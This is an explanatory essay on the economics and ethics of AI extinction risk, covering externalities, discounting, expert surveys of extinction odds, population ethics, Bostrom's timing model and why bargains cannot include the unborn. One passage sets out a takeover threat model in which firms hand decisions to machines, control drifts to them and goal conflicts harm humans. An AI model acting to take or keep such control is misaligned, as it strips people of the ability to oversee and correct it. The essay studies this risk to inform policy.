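# Future generations and the uncounted cost of AI extinction risk

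## What an external cost is and what extinction would take away

An external cost, or externality, is a cost that falls on someone who takes no part in the activity that causes it or in any deal about that activity. Economists developed the idea for smoke, noise and dirty rivers. Some now apply it to the risk of human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the people with something at stake in that risk do not yet exist.

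A household's wood stove saves its owner $300 each winter compared with gas, but the smoke costs the family next door $500 in air filters and doctor's visits. Even an owner who means no harm will light the stove if they count only their own savings, which leaves the two households together $200 worse off.

Economists have three classic answers. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou favoured a tax equal to the harm. A $500 tax would leave the owner $200 worse off for using the stove, so the owner would switch to gas. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the neighbours might settle the matter themselves. The family could offer the owner $400 to give up the stove, and each side would come out $100 ahead, provided they could meet and agree at little cost. The third answer is liability. A court makes the owner pay the family $500 after the event, and an owner who expects that judgment behaves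 much as if taxed. The tax requires an estimate of the harm, while bargaining and lawsuits require the neighbours to be there.

### Sums for harms that are uncertain, distant or deadly

The harm from smoke is certain, immediate and mostly mild, but an AI catastrophe might never happen, might be decades away and would kill people, so calculating its external cost requires three more tools.

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $500.

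The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists mark down a future benefit to compare it with a present one. At 5 per cent, $1,050 due next year is worth $1,000 today, and $1,000 due in fifty years is worth about $87.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people pay $10,000 each to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk, the VSL is $10,000 ÷ 0.001, or $10 million. US agencies use about that figure or more. The VSL measures how people trade money against small risks. Despite its name, it is not a price at which anyone would sell their life, and it may be a poor guide to what people would pay to escape a large risk. Estimating it also requires observing people's behaviour, and nobody can observe what an unborn person would pay.

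### Two losses

Extinction means the death of all humans with no successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause extinction, points out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction if anyone survived. A process that destroyed the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill the last survivors. The collapse of civilisation therefore does not imply extinction, nor is it a necessary step towards it. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that also covers futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs.

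Extinction would take away the remaining lives of about 8 billion living people. It would also prevent the lives of the unborn, meaning everyone who would come to exist after today if humanity survived. How many that is nobody knows, but they would overtake the living fairly soon. The world now has about 130 million births a year. If that fell to 100 million and stayed there, the unborn would match today's population after 80 years and would number 100 billion after a thousand. That is roughly how many humans have lived so far, on the figure in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a ministerial lecture. The lecture also cites an estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived. Numbers like that rest on bold assumptions about how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads, and the case for counting the unborn can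 do without them. A thousand ordinary years is enough to make the second loss much the larger by head count. (Whether people who never exist can lose anything is a serious dispute, and on a strict person-affecting view, where an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist, the second loss is no loss at all.)

The two losses are also external to different degrees. Anyone who builds a fatal AI system dies with everybody else, as do their family and shareholders, so a small part of the first loss falls on the person who caused it. The rest falls on other living people, who can vote, campaign and sue a company before extinction happens. The second loss falls entirely on people who are not yet alive and can do none of these things.

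### The survival term

Economists usually describe the welfare of a society as a stream running through time. The Australian Treasury's lecture adds one term to the usual formula to make room for extinction. With δ for the rate at which later welfare counts for less, it reads:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−δt) · u(cₜ) · Sₜ dt

The survival term Sₜ equals 1 in every year t in which humanity still exists and 0 after extinction. u(cₜ) is the welfare people get from consumption cₜ in year t. The factor e^(−δt) gives later welfare less weight solely because it comes later, at a yearly rate δ that economists call pure time preference. The integral adds up the results over all years from now on, and E averages the total over possible futures, weighting each by its probability.

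Even a severe disaster lowers c for some years but leaves S at 1, whereas extinction sets S to 0 permanently. If the world yields 100 units of welfare a year and δ is 2 per cent, the whole stream is worth 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 units. A disaster that halves welfare for ten years, followed by full recovery, removes about 450 of those units, while extinction removes all 5,000. If δ is 0.1 per cent instead, the same disaster removes slightly more, just under 500 units, but extinction removes 100,000.

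The cost of the disaster barely changes with δ because the disaster ends. Extinction costs whatever the rest of the future is worth, so a difference in δ that hardly affects the cost of a recession can change the cost of extinction twentyfold.

The formula does not separate the welfare of people alive today from that of people born later. Over the next few decades the stream includes both, and after a century or so nearly all of it belongs to people not yet born. The formula also has no separate term for the number of people. On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, no matter who enjoys it. Someone who holds that view would multiply each year's welfare per person by that year's population, which gives more weight to a future with more people.

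### What researchers and laboratory leaders say of the odds

An asteroid could also set S to 0. AI raises the question of external cost because people are choosing to build it, and many of them think it might kill everyone.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that once machines can do all economically valuable work better than people, firms and armies that keep humans in charge of decisions will lose to rivals that do not, and control will drift to the machines. ("p(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of disaster.) A conflict between the machines' goals and human ones, over energy for example, would then be enough to cause harm, even without hostility. Although the same technology might bring enormous wealth, they conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and that where nobody can bring the risk down to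 zero, a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to build it at all.

Most of the evidence on that probability comes from asking people. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, appears to be the newest large survey of researchers to report odds of extinction. The central question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this English wording from the 2023 round. The median answer in 2024 was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. In 2023 the median was 5 per cent and the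 mean 16.2 per cent.

The 10 per cent covers permanent subjection as well as extinction, so it is not a probability of extinction alone. A researcher who thought extinction impossible but permanent subjection fairly likely could honestly have answered 20 per cent. In the formula's terms, the question combines futures in which S drops to 0 with futures in which S stays at 1 but welfare stays low for ever.

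The sample also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. Wording also affects the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report of the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the survey put the question.

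The answers behind these medians varied widely. A quarter of the 2024 respondents answered 1 per cent or less, and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes these quartiles as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. A different panel gave figures that look lower, but it was asked a narrower question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median for the period to 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses fast. Sudden extinction is only one form such a catastrophe could take, so the same experts' estimates for it should be lower still.

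Laboratory leaders have tended to give probabilities for outcomes vaguer than extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of things going badly wrong at the scale of civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his remark alongside similar warnings from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Altman and senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

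Some of their staff are blunter. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. In filmed interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, a number he finds absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and admit that the sample is not representative, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

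Other specialists think such estimates are far too high. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), named individuals' estimates of the chance of doom run from under 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy), although they do not all mean the same thing by doom. Two critics in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* dispute the reasoning behind the estimates. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could readily produce a virus capable of killing everyone, since a single step out of order ruins the assembly. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that the prediction of extinction is unscientific because it cannot be disproved.

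Xing's point addresses only one route to extinction. Khlaaf's is harder to answer, because nobody can check a forecast of a unique event against a record of past ones. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where the odds are unknown. Still, a company that goes ahead is acting on some view of the odds, and treating an unverifiable risk as zero is also an estimate. The Australian Treasury's lecture accepts that expected-value calculations are hard to apply here but keeps them, arguing that there is no disciplined way to account for the scale of the loss without them.

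Counting only people alive today, the expected loss is large across most of the range of estimates. A 10 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a 1 per cent chance means 80 million. At 0.01 per cent, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, the expected loss is 800,000. The economist Charles Jones, whose work the lecture reports, finds that these losses can justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations.

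A developer deciding whether to build compares private gains with private costs. According to the Australian Treasury's lecture, more capable systems bring in profits, while much of the benefit of safer ones goes to rivals, other countries and later generations. Part of this gap arises among people alive today, because each country hopes that another will pay for safety. Governments have faced that problem before, over the climate and nuclear weapons, and have handled it with mixed success. Future generations pose a different problem, because their interests count only as far as people now alive decide to count them. The question is whether a contract, a share price, a government appraisal, a tax or a court judgment could make the developer take their loss into account.

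## Whether people who never exist can be victims

External costs normally fall on someone who would otherwise have been better off, as when smoke from the wood stove costs the family next door $500. But if AI kills everyone next year, a girl who would have been born in 2090 will never exist, and it is hard to say who has lost the life she would have had. John Broome, an economist who became a philosopher, described the difficulty in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999). If living were better for the girl than never existing, then never existing would be worse for her, but if she never exists, there is nobody for it to be worse for.

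Three plausible claims cannot all be true: a loss must be a loss to someone, people who never exist lose nothing, and extinction is worse than its effects on living people can explain. Much of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist, is about which of these claims to reject.

### The non-identity problem

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that the problem arises even when humanity survives. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive a month later have a different child. Any large policy affects whom people meet and when they have children. Parfit imagined a country that uses up its resources instead of conserving them. Its people live slightly better for a couple of centuries, and then their descendants live much worse. But none of those descendants would have existed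 if the country had conserved its resources.

Suppose conservation would have led to 100 million people with a lifetime welfare of 80 each, on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Depletion leads to a different 100 million people with a welfare of 50 each. None of the people who live after depletion can complain of being worse off, since they would never have existed under conservation. Most people still think depletion was the worse choice. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived.

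That principle applies only when both outcomes contain the same number of people, whereas extinction compares many people with none. Another proposed solution treats "the people of 2200" as a role that different individuals could fill, and objects that depleting resources leaves whoever fills it worse off. This also fails for extinction, which leaves no one to fill the role. A future in which humans survive under the permanent control of machines would be a non-identity case, since it would contain people who live badly. Counting the people whom extinction prevents from existing as victims requires a separate argument.

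### Peace and two wars

Parfit closed the same book with a comparison that many writers on extinction still start from. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills 100 per cent. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which difference is greater. He thought most people would say the difference between peace and the first war, whereas he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

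In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone causes 80 million more. The step from peace to the smaller war therefore causes 99 times as many deaths as the step from the smaller war to extinction. But the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and Parfit noted that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors would have had 100 billion descendants, the second step causes 80 million deaths and prevents 100 billion lives. By head count, that makes it more than twelve times as large as the first.

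He expected two groups to agree with him. The first was utilitarians like Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick argued for the total view, which holds that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Sidgwick also thought a universal refusal to have children would be the worst crime conceivable from a utilitarian standpoint. The second group cared about science, the arts and moral progress, and would regret that these had ended so near their beginning. They can regret this without supposing that anyone was deprived of a life.

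The total view drops the first of the three claims. On this view, a loss of value need not be a loss to anyone, and the 100 billion missing lives count in full. But if only total welfare matters, 10 billion people with 50 units of welfare each are a worse outcome than 1,000 billion people with 1 unit each, because 500 billion units are fewer than 1,000 billion. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and never accepted it, so he cannot have based his judgement about the two wars on the total view. Anyone who does use the total view to calculate the size of the second loss has to accept the Repugnant Conclusion too.

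### Neutral about making happy people

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson rejected the basis of Sidgwick's reasoning. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he argued that utilitarians should care about happiness because it is good for people, and that nobody is deprived when a possible person never exists. In *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), he condensed this position into a sentence that philosophers have quoted ever since: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, extinction is terrible because 8 billion people die, and the last 80 million deaths in Parfit's second war matter only as 80 million more deaths.

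David Heyd went further in *Genethics* (1992), arguing that things have value only in relation to people who value them. A choice about whether there will be any future people can therefore be judged only by the interests of the people already alive to make it. On this view, a whole generation that freely decided to have no children would wrong nobody. Heyd accepted that, by the same reasoning, parents who knowingly have a child whose life will be wretched do not wrong the child.

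Most people believe that a child's certain misery is a strong reason not to conceive it, but that a child's likely happiness is little or no reason to conceive it. Jeff McMahan named this belief "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981). Johann Frick defends it in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) by analogy with promises. Someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, he argues, the reason to care about people's welfare is a reason to ensure that if people exist, their lives go well. A couple can do this by treating their child well or by having none, but not by having a child who will suffer.

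If the Asymmetry is applied to extinction without qualification, it has the awkward implication that a painless end to humanity would be an improvement even if only 1 per cent of future people would have lives worse than nothing. Of 100 billion unborn people, extinction would spare a billion misery, which counts in its favour, while the 99 billion good lives it would prevent would not count against it. Defenders of the Asymmetry can reply that good lives may offset bad ones without giving any reason to create them. This reply avoids the implication but concedes that happy lives have some weight.

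In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that extinction would be bad because humanity itself has value, in something like the way a species or a language does. He thinks this gives people reason to keep humanity going whether or not each extra happy life adds anything. On this view, a population of 100 billion is not a hundred times as valuable as one of a billion, so the argument gives economists little help in choosing a figure for a tax.

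Broome was drawn to Narveson's view that adding a person is neutral, but came to think it could not be right. His argument in *Weighing Lives* (2004) needs only one possible person, here called Nora. It compares a world without her, a world where her wellbeing is 40 and a world where it is 60, with everyone else unaffected. If adding Nora is neutral, the second and third worlds are each exactly as good as the first, and so as good as each other. But the third is better than the second, because Nora exists in both and is better off in the third.

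A defender of neutrality can say that the worlds with and without Nora are incomparable rather than equal. Broome replies that this sort of neutrality is "greedy" because it cancels out real harms. Suppose a man, Omar, has a wellbeing of 50 unless Nora's existence makes him worse off. Nora at 60 with Omar at 45 is better than Nora at 40 with Omar at 50, since she gains 20 and he loses 5. If the better of these outcomes were worse than Omar at 50 without Nora, then Nora at 40 with Omar at 50 would be worse still. But neutrality implies that adding Nora without affecting Omar does not make the world worse. So the outcome in which Omar loses 5 is not worse than the original, even though the only person who was there to begin with is worse off.

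### A threshold for counting lives

Broome concluded that there must be a single level of welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, even if nobody can say exactly where it lies. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson worked out the mathematics in *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics* (2005). Write uᵢ for the lifetime welfare of person i and α for the critical level. The value of an outcome is then

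V = Σᵢ (uᵢ − α)

where the sum runs over everyone who ever lives. Setting α to 0 gives the total view. With α at 50, a life at 60 adds 10 and a life at 40 subtracts 10, even though the person living at 40 is glad to be alive.

How bad extinction is depends heavily on the critical level, α. Suppose 100 billion unborn people would have an average welfare of 60 units. On the total view, preventing their lives loses 6,000 billion units. With α at 50, the loss is 1,000 billion. With α at 70, preventing their lives counts as a gain of 1,000 billion, to set against the deaths of the living. Someone confident that the future will be very good can ignore the difference, but someone who expects it to be middling cannot be sure whether the missing lives are a loss or a gain.

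A positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding lives barely worth living lowers the total value. But it can also rank adding a few miserable lives above adding many decent ones. If the critical level α is 50, adding a hundred people at a welfare level of 45 lowers the total by 500, while adding five people in misery at −40 lowers it by only 450.

### Two definitions of efficiency

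Economists ran into the same dispute when they studied fertility. They usually call an outcome efficient, in Vilfredo Pareto's sense, if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. That test works only if the same people exist in every outcome, which isn't the case when parents decide how many children to have.

*Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) proposed two replacements that differ in how they treat potential people who are never born. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt use both in work on fertility and restate them in words. An outcome is A-efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off, counting only people alive in both outcomes. P-efficiency counts all potential people, including the unborn, so the economist must assign a welfare level to never existing.

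A case with one living person and one possible child is enough to show how these views differ. It assumes that raising the child lowers the living person's welfare by 2 units, and that never being born has a welfare of 0.

| | Humanity continues | Humanity ends with this generation |
|---|---|---|
| Living person's welfare | 10 | 12 |
| Child's welfare | 5 | 0 if counted |
| A-efficient? | No | Yes |
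| P-efficient? | Yes | Yes |

Only the living person exists in both outcomes, and that person does better if humanity ends. Continuing therefore wastes 2 units by the standard of A-efficiency, but nothing by the standard of P-efficiency, since ending humanity would take the child from 5 to 0.

If raising the child uses no resources and the living person has 10 either way, the two criteria now disagree about ending humanity. Ending humanity is P-inefficient, because continuing would give the child 5 without making anyone worse off, but it is still A-efficient.

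P-efficiency gives the unborn less protection than it first appears to. In the table, ending humanity is P-efficient because the living person gains from it, and it would still be P-efficient if the gain were a hundredth of a unit. The test takes the child's loss into account but provides no way to weigh that loss of 5 units against the living person's gain of 2. To conclude that continuing is better, someone has to add up welfare across people and compare 15 with 12, which means returning to the total view. The child's loss also depends on assigning never existing a welfare of 0. If the economist had assigned it 6, ending humanity would have been better for both the living person and the child. No observation could settle the figure, because nobody has ever chosen between living and never having lived.

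A-efficiency does not justify a lethal AI system. People alive today exist in every outcome that starts from now, including those in which they die early, so their deaths count as losses to them. The two definitions differ only in how they treat people who come later.

### What the living would lose

Even if people who never exist don't count, extinction caused by AI would still involve 8 billion early deaths. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that little else would make extinction wrong. She works from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject, and holds that only a person with something at stake can reject a principle. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong and accepts two: the pain and early death of those it kills, and the distress of those who know it is coming.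 She rejects the other two, the future people it prevents and the loss of civilisation and rational life, because neither involves a person with something at stake.

Samuel Scheffler thinks the living have a large stake in whether future generations exist. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He also considers a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. He conjectures that people in such worlds would lose heart. Cancer research and political reform would seem pointless to them, and perhaps even reading and music would appeal to them less. If he is right, much of what people value in their own lives depends on strangers being born after them, in some ways more than on their own survival.

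Scheffler offers this as an untested conjecture about attitudes. Susan Wolf, in a reply printed in the same book, doubted that such a widespread loss of interest would be likely or reasonable. The conjecture also applies imperfectly to AI. People in the infertile world have decades to despair, but a sudden extinction would leave no time for that. It would still frustrate people's projects. A researcher who had spent forty years on a vaccine for the next generation would have worked for nothing, even if she never found out. Those who think only felt harms count will not regard this as a harm.

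Even if people who never exist cannot be victims, extinction would impose an external cost on living people who care whether humanity continues. Researchers could in principle measure this cost by asking them what they would give up for humanity to survive after their own deaths. It may be small, since it depends on how much they care, and a generation that stopped caring would bear no such cost.

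### Bostrom's case for haste

Nick Bostrom's earlier papers argued for giving great weight to future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he leaves them out and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, roughly AI far beyond human ability, based on the length and quality of their own lives. He compares launching it to dangerous surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

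In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If x is the probability of failure, a launch today gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. The acceptable risk is this high because success adds so many years. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

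Most of the paper considers waiting until the technology is safer, rather than launching now or never launching. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. Each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, but a launch would have saved them only half the time, so the loss from waiting is about 1.25 points. This is smaller than the gain, so waiting is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and on Bostrom's formula the living should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19 per cent.

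Bostrom then adds a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after success, and some aversion to risking years of one's life. These change the launch dates but not the overall pattern. If the starting risk is 50 per cent or more and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the risk at launch is still about 21 per cent. If researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to test, the best plan is often to build that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

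Repeating the calculation for someone who cares only that humanity survives shows the effect of leaving out the unborn. That person does not count individual deaths during the wait, so the only downside of waiting is the background extinction hazard, the yearly probability that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. If that hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and the other numbers stay the same, the launch should wait about 38 years, until the risk from launching has fallen to about 1 per cent. Binder (2021) built a similar model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that.

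One of Bostrom's footnotes shows how he differs from Parfit. He notes that the probability of doom can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill half of all people counts the same as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Parfit meant his comparison of the two wars to show that such cases are very different.

Bostrom presents the person-affecting view as one perspective among several, leaves the impersonal one to later work, and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model counts people's well-being but ignores most of what they want. Bostrom does discuss care for others, but only among people alive today. He considers how grandparents feel about their grandchildren and the reverse, and finds that the two roughly cancel. He acknowledges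 only in a footnote that people may also have preferences about future generations. Häggström has such preferences and finds no place for them in the calculation. He adds that nobody should take a risk of this size without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom's paper never mentions.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic cited Scheffler's infertile world and argued that any elected politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on nuclear waste and the climate than on comforts for present voters, and often leave debts to later generations, so concern for existing citizens describes their behaviour better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. The critic agreed that governments care less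 about future people than present ones, but answered that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic's position is stronger, because even a small concern for each future person becomes large when multiplied by the number of people who might live. A voter who valued an unborn life at a hundredth of a living one would still treat the loss of 100 billion unborn lives as equivalent to a billion deaths.

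Another participant, drawing on a point by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, blamed the model's narrow idea of welfare more than its person-affecting starting point. If a view gives weight to the goals of existing people, and many of them want humanity to last, then humanity's survival matters for their sake. This seems right, and it means that Bostrom's high tolerances for risk follow from the person-affecting view only if we also assume that people care about little beyond their own remaining years.

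### External cost, impersonal loss or no loss

If Narveson is right, people who never exist lose nothing. The external cost of a fatal AI system then consists of the deaths of other living people and the loss of whatever stake they have in later generations, and a tax on developers should cover only those two harms. They may still justify heavy spending on safety.

The second loss is an external cost in the ordinary sense only if a person can lose by never existing, which P-efficiency requires economists to assume. On that assumption, people who are never born are third parties just as living bystanders are, and the developer should be charged for everything they would have had. Broome objects that there is no one to whom the developer could owe that money.

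Parfit and Frick, for different reasons, treat extinction as a loss of something valuable that need not be a loss to anyone. Such an impersonal loss is not an external cost under the strict definition, because it falls on nobody. A government could still tax activities that risk it, because a tax does not require a victim to receive the money. Lawsuits and private bargains do require a victim, so they cannot address an impersonal loss unless living people take it up as their own cause.

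## Why no bargain can include the unborn

Even if people who are never born lose something, they cannot pay a developer to hold back, whereas neighbours often settle such conflicts by paying each other.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, and he loses that money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. The law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd. Economists later named this result the Coase theorem.

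The Coase theorem holds only if bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called a "very unrealistic assumption". The law must first define who has the right to do what, since nobody can trade a right that doesn't exist. The parties then have to find each other, agree on terms, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Payment also has to reach whoever gives way.

Suppose a developer would gain 10 by releasing a risky AI system today. The living would together pay 6 to stop it, and the unborn would pay 30 if they could. If the law allows the release, the living offer up to 6 and the developer refuses. If the law lets the living forbid it, the developer could offer them 8, and they would accept. The developer releases the system under either rule, although stopping it would be worth 36 to the living and the unborn and would cost the developer only 10.

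The second case assumes that the living would accept the same sum they would pay. Faced with a risk of death, they might demand much more, and if they demanded more than 10, the outcome would depend on the law after all.

### The cost of bargaining among the living

Eight billion people cannot negotiate with a developer. If each unit in the example is $100 billion, the living would pay $600 billion, or $75 each, and each person would be tempted to let the others pay. Buying off one developer might also encourage others to threaten a release. Coase noticed this problem on a small scale, where a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just so that the farmer would pay him to shrink it.

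These are ordinary bargaining costs, and governments have usual ways of dealing with them. Coase discussed smoke that affects so many people across a city that a government rule may be cheaper than any private deal. He warned that such rules also have costs and are sometimes not worth having. But a government can at least count the living, tax them and ask them what they want.

If bargaining among the living cost nothing, they would offer the full 6, and the developer would still refuse. High negotiation costs can explain why a developer never receives the offer of 6, but they don't explain the missing 30.

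### Conditions that fail for any later generation

Nobody can find the people of 2200 or tell them the terms. Who they will be also depends on whether the release goes ahead, an instance of Parfit's non-identity problem. Broome shows in *Efficiency and future generations* how this upsets the usual economics of external costs. Economists normally assume that wherever there is an external cost, some alternative would suit at least one person better and nobody worse. But the person who would have preferred the alternative may not exist in it.

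Later generations also have no agent to act for them, although markets sometimes supply a rough substitute. Broome describes a forester choosing between oaks and redwoods that nobody will fell for centuries. She considers what the next owner will pay for the forest, which depends on what that owner expects the following one to pay, and so on until someone sells the timber. She therefore has a reason to serve customers who are not yet born, though only as well as these guesses allow. She has this incentive because she can sell the forest. Nobody owns humanity's survival or can sell it, so nobody alive profits by guessing correctly that the unborn would pay 30 for it.

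The last difficulty is payment. Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, imagine two islands, Windward and Leeward, with smog from the first blowing over the second. The Leeward Islanders would gladly pay for cleaner air, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. Later generations seem similarly unable to pay earlier ones.

Broome and Foley find two ways round this. First, if the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can cut the smog and keep some of the gifts as payment. People alive today likewise leave roads, cities and natural resources behind, and could leave less. Second, because lives overlap, a young worker can pay a larger pension to someone old today and collect a larger pension decades later from people not yet born. So although the unborn cannot hand over money, the living can in effect collect payment from them. But the unborn cannot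 make the living agree to such a deal or keep their side of it.

### What fails only for extinction

People harmed by leaking nuclear waste in 2200 may be able to sue the company that inherited the site, tax its owners or refuse to honour old debts. A company or state that expects to be around then therefore has some reason to take care now. Extinction would leave no claimant, court or defendant, so no later settlement could make up for what the original bargain left out.

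This weakens even a deal among the living. A farmer can go to court if a cattle-raiser takes his money and keeps the third steer, but if a developer took 10 and still released a fatal system, nobody would be alive to sue. Inspectors would have to catch the breach before the release, so checking compliance, the last item on Coase's list, becomes the most important.

### The missing market

In a lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh called human extinction "the ultimate market failure", because most of the people with the biggest stake in avoiding it are not yet born. They have no market in which to show what survival is worth to them. He writes the problem as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that an effort M to reduce the risk benefits society more than it benefits the people who would have to make it. In the example, stopping the release is worth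 36 to society and 6 to people now alive.

Leigh grants that this part of his argument depends on giving weight to future people. If the unborn count for nothing, the benefit of stopping the release is only 6, and the bargain that lets it go ahead is efficient. If their 30 counts at a fraction w of its full value, stopping is better and the bargain is inefficient when 6 + 30w is more than 10, or when w is above about 13 per cent.

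Broome and Foley's islands raise a different doubt about calling extinction risk a market failure. As long as nothing, including payment, can travel upwind, cutting the smog helps one island only by hurting the other. The smog is then unfair to the Leeward Islanders but not inefficient in Pareto's sense. Similarly, if the unborn could never pay the living, extinction risk would be an injustice to them but not, strictly speaking, a market failure, and Leigh's phrase would be inaccurate.

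### Parents as stand-ins

Perhaps the unborn need no seat at the table because their ancestors care about them. Robert Barro built a model of this kind in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974), in which each generation cares about its own consumption and about its children's welfare. In its simplest form,

Uₜ = u(cₜ) + βUₜ₊₁

where Uₜ is the welfare of generation t, u(cₜ) is what it gets from its own consumption, and β is the weight it gives its children. The children care about their own children in turn, so the first generation indirectly cares about all its descendants. But the concern fades. If β is one half, grandchildren count for a quarter and the tenth generation for about a thousandth.

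Suppose the unborn's 30 consists of 1 for each of the next thirty generations, and the living's 6 covers only their own interests. If parents value their children's welfare at half their own (β = 1/2), concern for descendants adds about 1. The total is then about 7, but stopping the release takes more than 10. Parents would have to value their children's welfare at just over 80 per cent of their own to reach that.

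People clearly have some concern for their descendants. Broome and Foley point out that most people with wealth leave some of it behind, though they could have exchanged it all for an income that stops at death. But Barro's chain of concern leaves out people without children, and he assumes that there will be a next generation. He also treats each family as a separate line, but a child usually has sixteen great-great-grandparents, each of whom can hope that the other fifteen will pay to protect the child.

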